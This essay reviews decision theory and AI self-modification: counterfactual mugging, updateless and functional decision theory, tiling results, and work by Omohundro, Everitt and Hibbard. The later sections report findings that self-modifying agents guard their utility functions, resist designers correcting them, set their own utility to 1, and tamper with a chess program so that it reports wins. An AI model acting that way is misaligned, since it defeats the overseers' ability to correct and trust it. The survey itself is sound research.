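Information makes the difference. Suppose the coin has already landed under a cup, and the agent can bind itself before anyone lifts the cup. It can't affect the coin, but binding itself is still worth $45. If someone then lifts the cup and shows heads, the agent would pay up to $10 to be free again. It still wants only money, and its willingness to pay on heads would still determine what Omega did on tails, but it has learned that the coin landed heads. EDT doesn't help here, just as it doesn't with Drescher's transparent boxes, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about anything it wants to know.

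In Nesov's version, the agent first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money. With more warning, it could have bound itself to pay by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused. Instead, it has to decide whether to pay without having had that chance.

DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that an agent's later self has no duty to follow the earlier self's plan, even if they have the same values. He regards them as separate decision-makers with different evidence. The earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but merely intending something doesn't bind anyone. If the later self isn't bound, it should do what is best given what it now knows. He answers the objection that a policy of paying makes the most money by saying that this is true only under the earlier self's probabilities, which the later self has good reason to have stopped using.

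He illustrates this with the hitchhiker whom a driver rescues from the desert in the hope of payment. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who values the rescue just as much, meets them in the city, and the driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks the rescued hitchhiker is in the same position. But the comparison leaves out that the driver's decision depended on a prediction about the hitchhiker, not the mother. Someone who thinks being predicted gives an agent a reason to pay will not find the two cases alike.

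DiGiovanni's selves also differ from the brothers to whom Strotz compared a person's successive selves. The brothers want different things and would still disagree if they shared everything they knew. The selves in counterfactual mugging want the same thing, and they disagree about what to do only because the later one knows how the coin landed.

### Three sources of inconsistency

In all these cases an agent makes a plan that it will not carry out if left free. Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a list of complete plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. A plan can be choosable without being implementable because the agent's values, causal position or information can change along the way.

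One can test whether an agent's values have changed by asking its earlier and later selves to rank complete outcomes, ignoring how likely each outcome is and how the agent might bring it about.

| Case | Earlier ranking | Later ranking | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Sail on, then join the Sirens | Join the Sirens, then sail on | Values |
| Present-biased agent | $150 on day 11, then $100 on day 10 | $100 on day 10, then $150 on day 11 | Values |
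| CDT agent in Newcomb's problem | More money above less | The same | Causal position |
| Government setting inflation | Lower cost above higher | The same | Causal position |
| Agent in counterfactual mugging | More money above less | The same | Information |

If the rankings match, the next question is whether the later self would return to the plan if it forgot what it had learned. The agent that saw heads would, but the CDT agent wouldn't, because it needs to know only that the prediction is over, and it knew in advance that this time would come. Newcomb's Soda requires a small adjustment, because there the change for the EDT agent is in what its choice is evidence of, which matters to it as causal position matters to a CDT agent.

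The test has a surprising result for the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky, following McClennen, groups with Ulysses. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. At 12:05 a switch determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the 33/34 chance. Before noon, a person with these preferences will pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, they will pay another penny to set it back.

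Such a person ranks $2,500 above $2,400 and $2,400 above nothing before and after the roll. If they forgot that the game had continued, they would want the gamble again. So by the test, their information changed but their values didn't. But an expected utility maximiser would learn the same thing and leave the switch alone, because the roll multiplies the chances of winning under both settings by the same factor.

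New information therefore creates a conflict only for agents that choose in certain ways. The same is true of causal position, which creates a conflict for a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem but not for an EDT agent. These agents can remove the conflict by changing how they decide, without changing how they rank outcomes. Ulysses could also become resolute and keep to his plan, but he would then be acting against what he wanted at the time.

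### Selfish copies

The test is harder to apply when an agent's values refer to the agent itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that is about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate, but it would not do so after the copying. They hold that its preferences stay the same throughout. The agent wants a high payoff for itself at both times, but before the copying "itself" can refer to both of the players it will become, and afterwards each player uses the word to refer only to itself.

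Call the players Left and Right, and suppose that the original agent cares equally about both.

| Left's payoff, Right's payoff | Value to the agent before copying | Value to Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0, 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original agent ranks mutual cooperation highest, while Left would rather exploit Right. If we describe the outcomes without using the word "me", the ranking has changed, so the agent's values have changed as well as its causal position. But if Left is plainly the original and the agent only ever cared about Left, the ranking stays the same and only the causal position changes. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because only one agent is paid.

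A simpler case comes from the discussion under Wei Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). A selfish agent will be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units. The chooser, if it is still selfish, takes 1 unit for itself. The case involves no prediction, and the chooser fully controls who gets what, so a change of causal position can't explain the conflict.

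In one sense, the chooser's values haven't changed, because it still wants pleasure for "me". A commenter on Dai's post compares this sort of value to a number that gives the location of some data in a computer's storage. If someone copies the number to another computer, the number is the same but it leads to different data. Whether the copies kept the agent's values then depends on whether we compare the numbers or the data.

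If the selfish copies have kept the same values because each one favours "me", then the present-biased agent ought to have kept the same values too, because it discounts by distance from "now" in the same way every day. The standard example of a preference reversal would then not be a reversal. If we instead describe outcomes by date and by name, both the present-biased agent and the selfish copies have changed their values.

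But the chooser has also learned which copy it is. Suppose it forgot this and thought it was equally likely to be either copy. It would then expect half a unit from a policy of keeping the pleasure and one unit from giving it away, so it would go back to the original plan. By the test of forgetting, the conflict comes from new information.

Dai describes two designs for a selfish agent that fit these two readings. One has a fixed utility function that depends on the agent's own perceptions. The other begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so an observer couldn't tell from the refusal which design the agent had.

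The difference matters if the agent can edit itself. Dai expects an AI of the second design to freeze its current values, since this serves them best. A person with the same history might instead decide that the changes were a mistake and try to go back to earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

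## Is there a decision procedure that never gives an agent reason to replace it?

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has reason to rewrite itself, and so does an EDT agent that expects to learn something before it chooses. Their successors are stable, but how each successor acts depends on when the original agent wrote it. An agent could avoid both problems by starting with a procedure that it never had reason to replace. Yudkowsky calls such a procedure reflectively consistent.

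### Must a decision theory recommend itself?

Demski and colleagues treat reflective consistency as a test of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails the test, but choosing options alphabetically passes it, so the test can only rule theories out.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure someone should use to choose. A chess player wins by checkmating the king, but a beginner who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, someone may do more good by keeping promises and standing by friends than by calculating the total effect of every act. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess acts, dispositions and rules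 separately. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even when it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell who will cooperate.

The CDT agent is more like someone with a reputation for weighing up whether to keep each promise than like the chess player. Both lose out because of how others respond to the way they decide. Chess players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate every line of play, but a CDT agent would rewrite itself before Newcomb's problem even if it could calculate everything.

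Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay, accepting that assessing an act is different from assessing a procedure. But he points out that CDT and EDT agents, by their own standards, would often choose functional decision theory (FDT) for their later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts. MacAskill gives up that link, and anyone willing to do the same can remain a causal decision theorist.

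### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory. Dai imagined being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output. The algorithm should consider every program that runs it, or something logically equivalent, on that same input, and return the output that leads to the best results across those programs. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction is one of those programs. The agent has seen how the coin landed, but it gives the other result as much weight as it did before the toss, so it pays.

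In Demski and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, an agent using this first version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation *o* with the action *a* that maximises

E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the agent's own policy, which it may be uncertain about, and *u* is its utility. The agent calculates the expectation from its prior beliefs. An EDT agent would also condition on having observed *o*. UDT 1.0 drops that condition, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains.

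An agent that never updates can still respond sensibly to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw the agent states the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. Across all the possible orders, the best response to any history of draws is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent's predictions therefore change after every draw just as they would if it had updated.

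MacAskill overlooks this when he objects that an agent that expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would still have to choose avocado after tasting both and finding that it prefers hummus. As Demski replies, the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility, even by the agent's prior, than "eat avocado whatever I find out".

In 2010, Dai reported a different fault in UDT 1.0. In the example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout.

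| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |

Suppose that at the second press the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it pressed green the first time, and doesn't take its present choice as evidence about the earlier one. Green then has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. It will press red whenever it thinks the chance that it pressed green earlier is below one third. If it has similar doubts at the first press, it will press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. This can happen only because the agent knows which press it is making. If the two occasions looked identical, a single choice would determine both presses, and it would choose green.

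Dai's repaired version, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose its whole policy at once. It picks the policy π that maximises

E(u | π\* = π)

An agent that presses one of two buttons on each of two occasions has four possible policies, and pressing green both times gives the best result. A UDT 1.0 agent that expected to misjudge the buttons would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent before choosing.

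### Which parts of the procedure change?

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses Pearl's causal diagrams to make the difference precise. For each variable, the paper adds a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead to the prediction from the decision rule, but not from the decision itself.

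Their formulas for the expected utility of an option are

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

where Obs is what the agent has observed. To act as it would have bound itself to act, a CDT agent has to make two changes. It must select a decision rule in place of a decision, and it must stop conditioning on its observations.

Drescher's transparent boxes show why a CDT agent needs both changes. Suppose the agent can see the million. If it selects a rule but still conditions on what it sees, the million is there under every rule, so the best rule is to take both boxes. If it selects an act without conditioning on what it sees, intervening on the act cuts the act off from the rule that the predictor examined, so the agent again takes both. An agent that makes both changes leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box. With a predictor who is right 99%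 of the time, it can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for an ordinary CDT or EDT agent.

MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories on three problems.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
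| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT does not cooperate with the twin because changing one player's rule has no physical effect on the other's. An FDT agent cooperates because it uses a "logical" notion of cause, in which its algorithm's output affects both players.

People can test physical effects with randomised experiments, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover logical effects. An updateless EDT agent doesn't need to discover them, because it can learn everything it needs by observing how similar agents have fared. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. UDT 1.1, as Demski and colleagues write it, has the same form as updateless EDT.

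### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems". They illustrate this with a blackmailer who, like the researcher with the virus, acts only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then gets a letter and must either pay her $1,000 or lose $1,000,000.

Suppose the blackmailer would wrongly expect payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying always attracts the blackmail and costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter, though it would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. The agent also doesn't want to switch to CDT temporarily. It assesses the switch in the same way as the payment, and an algorithm that switches to CDT whenever it receives a letter will attract letters.

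Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. This excludes worlds that punish agents for following FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a forum post from June 2026, describes one such world, where the government tortures everyone who accepts the theory.

It is harder to say what else the restriction rules out. Suppose players lose a game whenever they do what a copy of a particular FDT agent would do. The payoff depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, but they admit they have no general way to separate such games from fair ones.

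Schwarz gives another awkward case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a man who follows CDT has none and is happier.

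A reader objected that the story is contradictory if every generation is certain to choose alike, but Schwarz meant only a strong resemblance between father and son. By FDT's own standard, the man has no reason to give up FDT, because he would judge that change too by asking whether he would have been born. He can therefore be reflectively consistent and still make a choice that makes his actual life worse.

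### When are two processes running the same algorithm?

FDT is stated in terms of algorithms, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm something runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same abroad as here, but the same thing if it has the opposite meaning there. Nothing in the machines determines which is right, so nothing would determine whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm.

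He also argues that most predictors wouldn't run anything like it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. If one changed the predictor's method in small steps from a crude statistical cue to a full simulation, some tiny step would have to change which choice is right under FDT.

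Demski isn't troubled by the last point, since a tiny change in probability can tip any expected utility maximiser from one act to another. He also isn't sure that an agent should take one box when the predictor knows only its nationality. But he agrees that nobody has a satisfactory account of how the world would differ if an algorithm gave another output, and he would consider this damning if other theories could avoid it. He thinks they can't, because an agent that is a computer program may be able to work out what it will do, and then has to consider alternatives it can prove won't happen.

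Schwarz's objection is more technical. If an algorithm returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" means supposing something mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, including both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presented FDT in a philosophy journal, also relies on this kind of supposition.

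### Why a UDT 1.1 agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues replace the loose idea of fairness with an exact assumption. They call an agent at a single moment of choice an agent-moment, and say that one agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones. Earlier research on tiling studied agents that had to prove their successors safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far such agents can trust their own proofs, but agents that reason with probabilities don't face that obstacle.

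A policy in their model is a list of responses to observations, and a self-modifying action overwrites some of those responses. Each self-modifying action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or make the same movements without rewiring anything. A policy's "effective policy" is the list that results from replacing every self-modifying action with its double and writing in the changes the original action would have made.

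Suppose an agent's policy is to use an editor at 7am to make itself take one box at 9am, when it would otherwise have taken both. Its effective policy is to pretend to use the editor at 7am and take one box at 9am anyway.

The assumption of Policy Fairness is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Punishing agents for walking east is compatible with this, because they can walk another way, but punishing them for running on the wrong processor is not. The proof that UDT 1.1 tiles is then short:

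1. Take any policy that includes self-modification and work out its effective policy.
2. The effective policy contains no self-modification, so its own effective policy is itself.
3. By Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy there is therefore an equally good one without self-modification, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

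The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and acting as the modified agent would, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will do. Policy Fairness also excludes many practical reasons for self-modification from the theorem's scope. For example, if a rewrite would let the agent behave the same way on half the electricity, the rewrite has value that doesn't come from behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply.

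Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. A UDT 1.1 agent decides everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation, so the earlier agent has no later decision to trust. No powerful agent could work like that, because it has to think about new situations as they arise. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle: an agent should be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

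### Trusting choices one can't foresee

A UDT 1.0 agent makes each choice separately, so it is a better model of an agent that has to trust its later self. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as it does with the buttons. Demski and colleagues therefore add an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as what it actually does.

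The red-pressing agent violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, worth $10 instead of $5, but at the second press the agent values green at $2 and red at $4. If its first press could also rewrite its response to the second request, pressing green and forcing a second green would be worth $10, so the agent would have a clear reason to modify itself.

With Policy Coordination as well as Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The authors aren't happy with this either, because the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

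In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. It knows that UDT 1.0 will select its later choice, but it needn't know what that choice will be. It values modifying itself to do something exactly as much as pretending to modify itself and doing the thing anyway. It also expects its separate choices to fit together and its later choice to be at least as good as the best one it could force now, so it gains nothing by forcing a choice.

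This respects the Vingean Principle only slightly better. Demski and colleagues compare the last expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also covers only modifications that each change one response, and it requires an agent that can reason accurately about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

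### Paying for worlds that didn't happen

An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself because it already acts as if bound, but this leaves it worse off whenever it ends up in the unlucky branch. In counterfactual mugging, for example, it hands over money and gets nothing back. MacAskill's Bomb case has higher stakes.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that this was her prediction. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet another predictor. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. FDT therefore violates a condition that MacAskill thinks any decision theory should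 meet, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should take the act that brings the most.

Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Given the probabilities in the story, an agent disposed to go left almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. Going left is therefore the better policy if the agent would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death for $100, which means it values avoiding that death at less than $100 trillion trillion. He adds that a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to face it, and that one should judge policies by how they do across all the ways the situation could have gone.

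Another reader of MacAskill's essay thought the case does count against UDT for human beings. If the simulation also sees a bomb, then an agent that sees one may be the simulation. A selfish agent would go right, because going left will kill it if it is real, and its choice doesn't matter to it if it is the simulation. But a UDT agent's utility function ranks histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it can't be selfish in this way. A selfish person who adopted UDT would have to start caring about their copies.

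Schwarz compares theories by how well agents do in a given problem, however they got into it. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the debate as stuck between opposing intuitions and takes up the suggestion that the two sides are trying to do different things.

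### Foolish priors and hasty commitments

An updateless agent also depends on having a sensible prior. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid up had it been odd. Before calculating anything, the agent gave a 99% chance that the digit was even, but it can now prove that the digit is odd. Judged by the early guess, a policy of paying is still worthwhile at any price up to $9,900, so a UDT agent that held on to that guess would pay thousands of dollars for a prize it could never have won.

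Demski and colleagues prefer to model an agent with limited computing power using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before settling them. They call its early beliefs "terrible" because they can be almost anything. They hope that a UDT agent could act as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. In their example, Omega tosses a biased coin, and the agent doesn't know the bias but sees some practice tosses. The stakes are again $10 on heads and $100 on tails.

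If Omega bases its payment only on what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them too, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. In general, when a UDT agent's choice has no noticeable effect on how likely other branches are or how well things go in them, the agent acts as though it had updated. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when the agent learns by calculating instead of observing. They conjecture that further constraints on its early beliefs would be enough.

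The theorems also concern a single agent with settled beliefs about its environment, and Demski notes that the case for UDT is clearest there. With two such agents, each may want to commit before the other does. Take the Ultimatum Game, again with $10 to split. A proposer does best to offer $9 if it learns that the responder has a fixed policy of rejecting anything less. But if the proposer has a fixed policy of offering $1, a responder that learns of it does best to accept. Each gains if the other adapts, so each has a reason to settle its policy before it knows anything about the other. If both commit to these policies, they end up with nothing. CDT and EDT agents are less prone to this because they can't credibly threaten to do something that will leave them worse off when the time comes.

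### Can a CDT agent get there by doubting where it is?

A CDT agent might reach the ex ante best policy without changing its procedure if it thought it might be inside the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues examine the limits of this idea. If the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, one-boxing is better under CDT by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any probability above about 0.1% is enough, as long as the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money.

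The probability that the agent is the simulation is less obvious when the predictor is only 75% accurate. Cooper and colleagues model her as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. The agent then faces the choice once on heads and twice on tails. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at one half, which makes the chance of being the simulation one quarter. "Thirders" count each occasion equally, which makes that chance one third.

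Both groups would take one box, but the thirders' figures match the ex ante calculation. They calculate that one-boxing is better by about $332,667. Multiplying this by 1.5, the average number of times the agent faces the choice, gives $499,000, the ex ante difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

Other people's choices can depend on the agent's in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice, and a drug erases Theodora's memory between the two choices. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Dorothea gets the same figure if she imagines that Theodora simulates her three times before each choice and does what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she should think there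 is a one in seven chance that she is the real Dorothea.

An exact simulation model exists only when the other party's policy depends on the agent's through certain polynomials. If the dependence is continuous, so that a small change in the agent's policy never produces a jump in the other's, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If the dependence has a slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues can assign suitable probabilities directly, without assuming that anyone runs a simulation.

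In the exact and smooth cases, they prove that the ex ante best policy is among those a CDT agent could settle on. It may not be the only one, so an agent that expected to settle on a worse policy could still have reason to bind itself. The method can also fail when the dependence changes abruptly, as it would if a twin cooperated only with someone at least 90% likely to cooperate. For some problems with such abrupt changes, no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is will always make CDT compatible with the best policy.

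## When will an expected-utility agent leave its own policy and utility function alone?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have asked whether a system that can edit itself will keep the goals its designers gave it, and several have argued or proved that it will. Their proofs are consistent with the case of the CDT agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem, even though they seem to conflict with it, because of what the proofs assume about the agent and its surroundings.

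### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent's changes to itself affect everything it does afterwards. Making its algorithms more efficient will help it pursue its goal from then on, but even a slight change to the goal may lead it to spend all that time working against what it wants now.

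Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent has to judge this suggestion by its current goal, and by that goal the suggestion is terrible. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

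Omohundro therefore expects a system to protect its goal while improving how it pursues it, but he allows for exceptions. An agent might value only the time during which its stored utility function equals zero, and so should overwrite that function. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is closer to the CDT agent's case. An agent may add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show others the new function to deter them. The 2013 paper adds that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals.

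### Two kinds of self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent acts at each step and then receives a percept (whatever it observes) from its environment. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. The agent discounts later steps by a constant factor γ, also between 0 and 1, so its expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

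In the usual version of this model, actions change only the world. Here every action has a second part that changes the agent:

- In policy modification, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which policy will pick its next action.
- In utility modification, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. Its later self then follows a policy that is best by the new function.

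An agent leaves itself alone by choosing its current policy or utility function again. Learning doesn't count as modification, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history, including those in which the agent learns something. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any edit at any step. Real agents have less power to modify themselves, so a guarantee that holds for this agent should also hold for real ones.

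Changing an agent's policy and changing its utility function overlap heavily, since every policy is optimal for some utility function. The two differ only for an agent that evaluates future outcomes by the utility function it will have then.

### Three ways of valuing the future

The designer of a self-modifying agent has to decide which utility function the agent uses to judge a possible future, and whose choices it expects in that future. Everitt and colleagues compare three answers. At step *t*, the agent maximises one of these:

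Hedonistic: E[ Σₖ γ^(k−t) · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

Ignorant: E[ Σₖ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ) ]

Realistic: E\*[ Σₖ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ) ]

The sum runs over every step *k* from *t* onward, and hₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k* apart from the agent's edits to itself. E is the expectation if the agent's current policy picks all its future actions. E\* is the expectation if each action comes from whichever policy the agent has installed by then.

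A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that future as though modifying itself would not affect its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how modifying itself will affect its later choices. All three can start with the same utility function and beliefs, and differ only in their decision procedures.

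### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The agent's initial utility function equals its reward, which is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether its move was legal and on who has won. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

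Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.9 and that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, while careless play earns 0.1. The agent can make a good move in the same step as its edit, and after that it has no reason to play well.

| Agent | Value of setting its utility to 1 | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 1.4 | 5 |

A hedonistic agent will change its own utility function. Theorem 14 in the paper states that always setting the utility function to 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because this policy achieves the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ). The same holds if the agent foresees how its later self will behave, because it doesn't mind playing badly as long as its later self is content. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead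 be indifferent to being shut down.

The ignorant agent may or may not type the command, because it gives the same value to two policies that differ only in an edit they make at some step (Theorem 15). It could edit itself for no reason, expecting 5 and getting 1.4, or damage its own circuits by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, rests on that assumption. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI treats its policy as fixed whatever happens in the environment.

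The realistic agent foresees that a later self with a constant utility of 1 would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone. It might still tamper with the chess program to report wins. The theorems don't cover this because it would change the agent's observations rather than its utility function.

### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic formula. At every later step, the policy it has installed by then picks an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one its first policy would have picked. The proof works one step at a time:

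1. Neither the environment nor the utility function responds to edits, so the best value the agent can still achieve doesn't depend on which edits it has made.
2. The first policy acts optimally. Suppose that the policy at step *t* does too.
3. Suppose that this policy nevertheless installs a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept some positive probability.
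4. If the agent had taken the same action in the world but installed its first policy instead, it would have done at least as well after every percept and better after that one.
5. The policy at step *t* was therefore not acting optimally, which contradicts step 2. So the successor acts optimally as well, and the argument moves on to the next step.

The agent can still edit itself without contradicting the theorem. It may switch to faster code that makes the same choices, or halve all its utilities, which changes none of its choices. It may also install a policy that would act badly in situations its own actions never lead to.

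Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what the realistic formula maximises. This result assumes that the agent's first policy is already optimal. Designers often make a learning agent explore, which means trying actions that look worse in order to find out more about them. Exploring usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop. It would then have changed how it decides because it kept the same utility function. For similar reasons, a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function, and an agent whose utility function was supposed to change as it learned would try to keep it fixed.

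### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2011) had already proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He proposed utility functions that would discourage agents from tampering with their own observations to make the world look better than it is, and then asked whether an agent might edit such a function to delude itself after all. In Proposition 4, he shows that the agent will always keep its current program if it discounts at a constant rate, the environment can neither read nor write its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement.

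Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to make an edit that gains nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, follows the same rule and changes its code only after proving that the change is better according to its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues don't need to assume that an agent stays as it is whenever it is indifferent. In their theorem, the agent can break ties however it likes and still makes only harmless changes. They also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant chess agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so under Hibbard's assumption it will never type it. Hibbard's result therefore can't distinguish an agent that understands the danger from one that doesn't notice it.

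Hibbard also explains why his proposition doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent can't recognise a better model of the world by forecasting with its old one, so it has to compare the models with what it has already observed. In the framework, this comparison is ordinary learning.

### What the assumptions leave out

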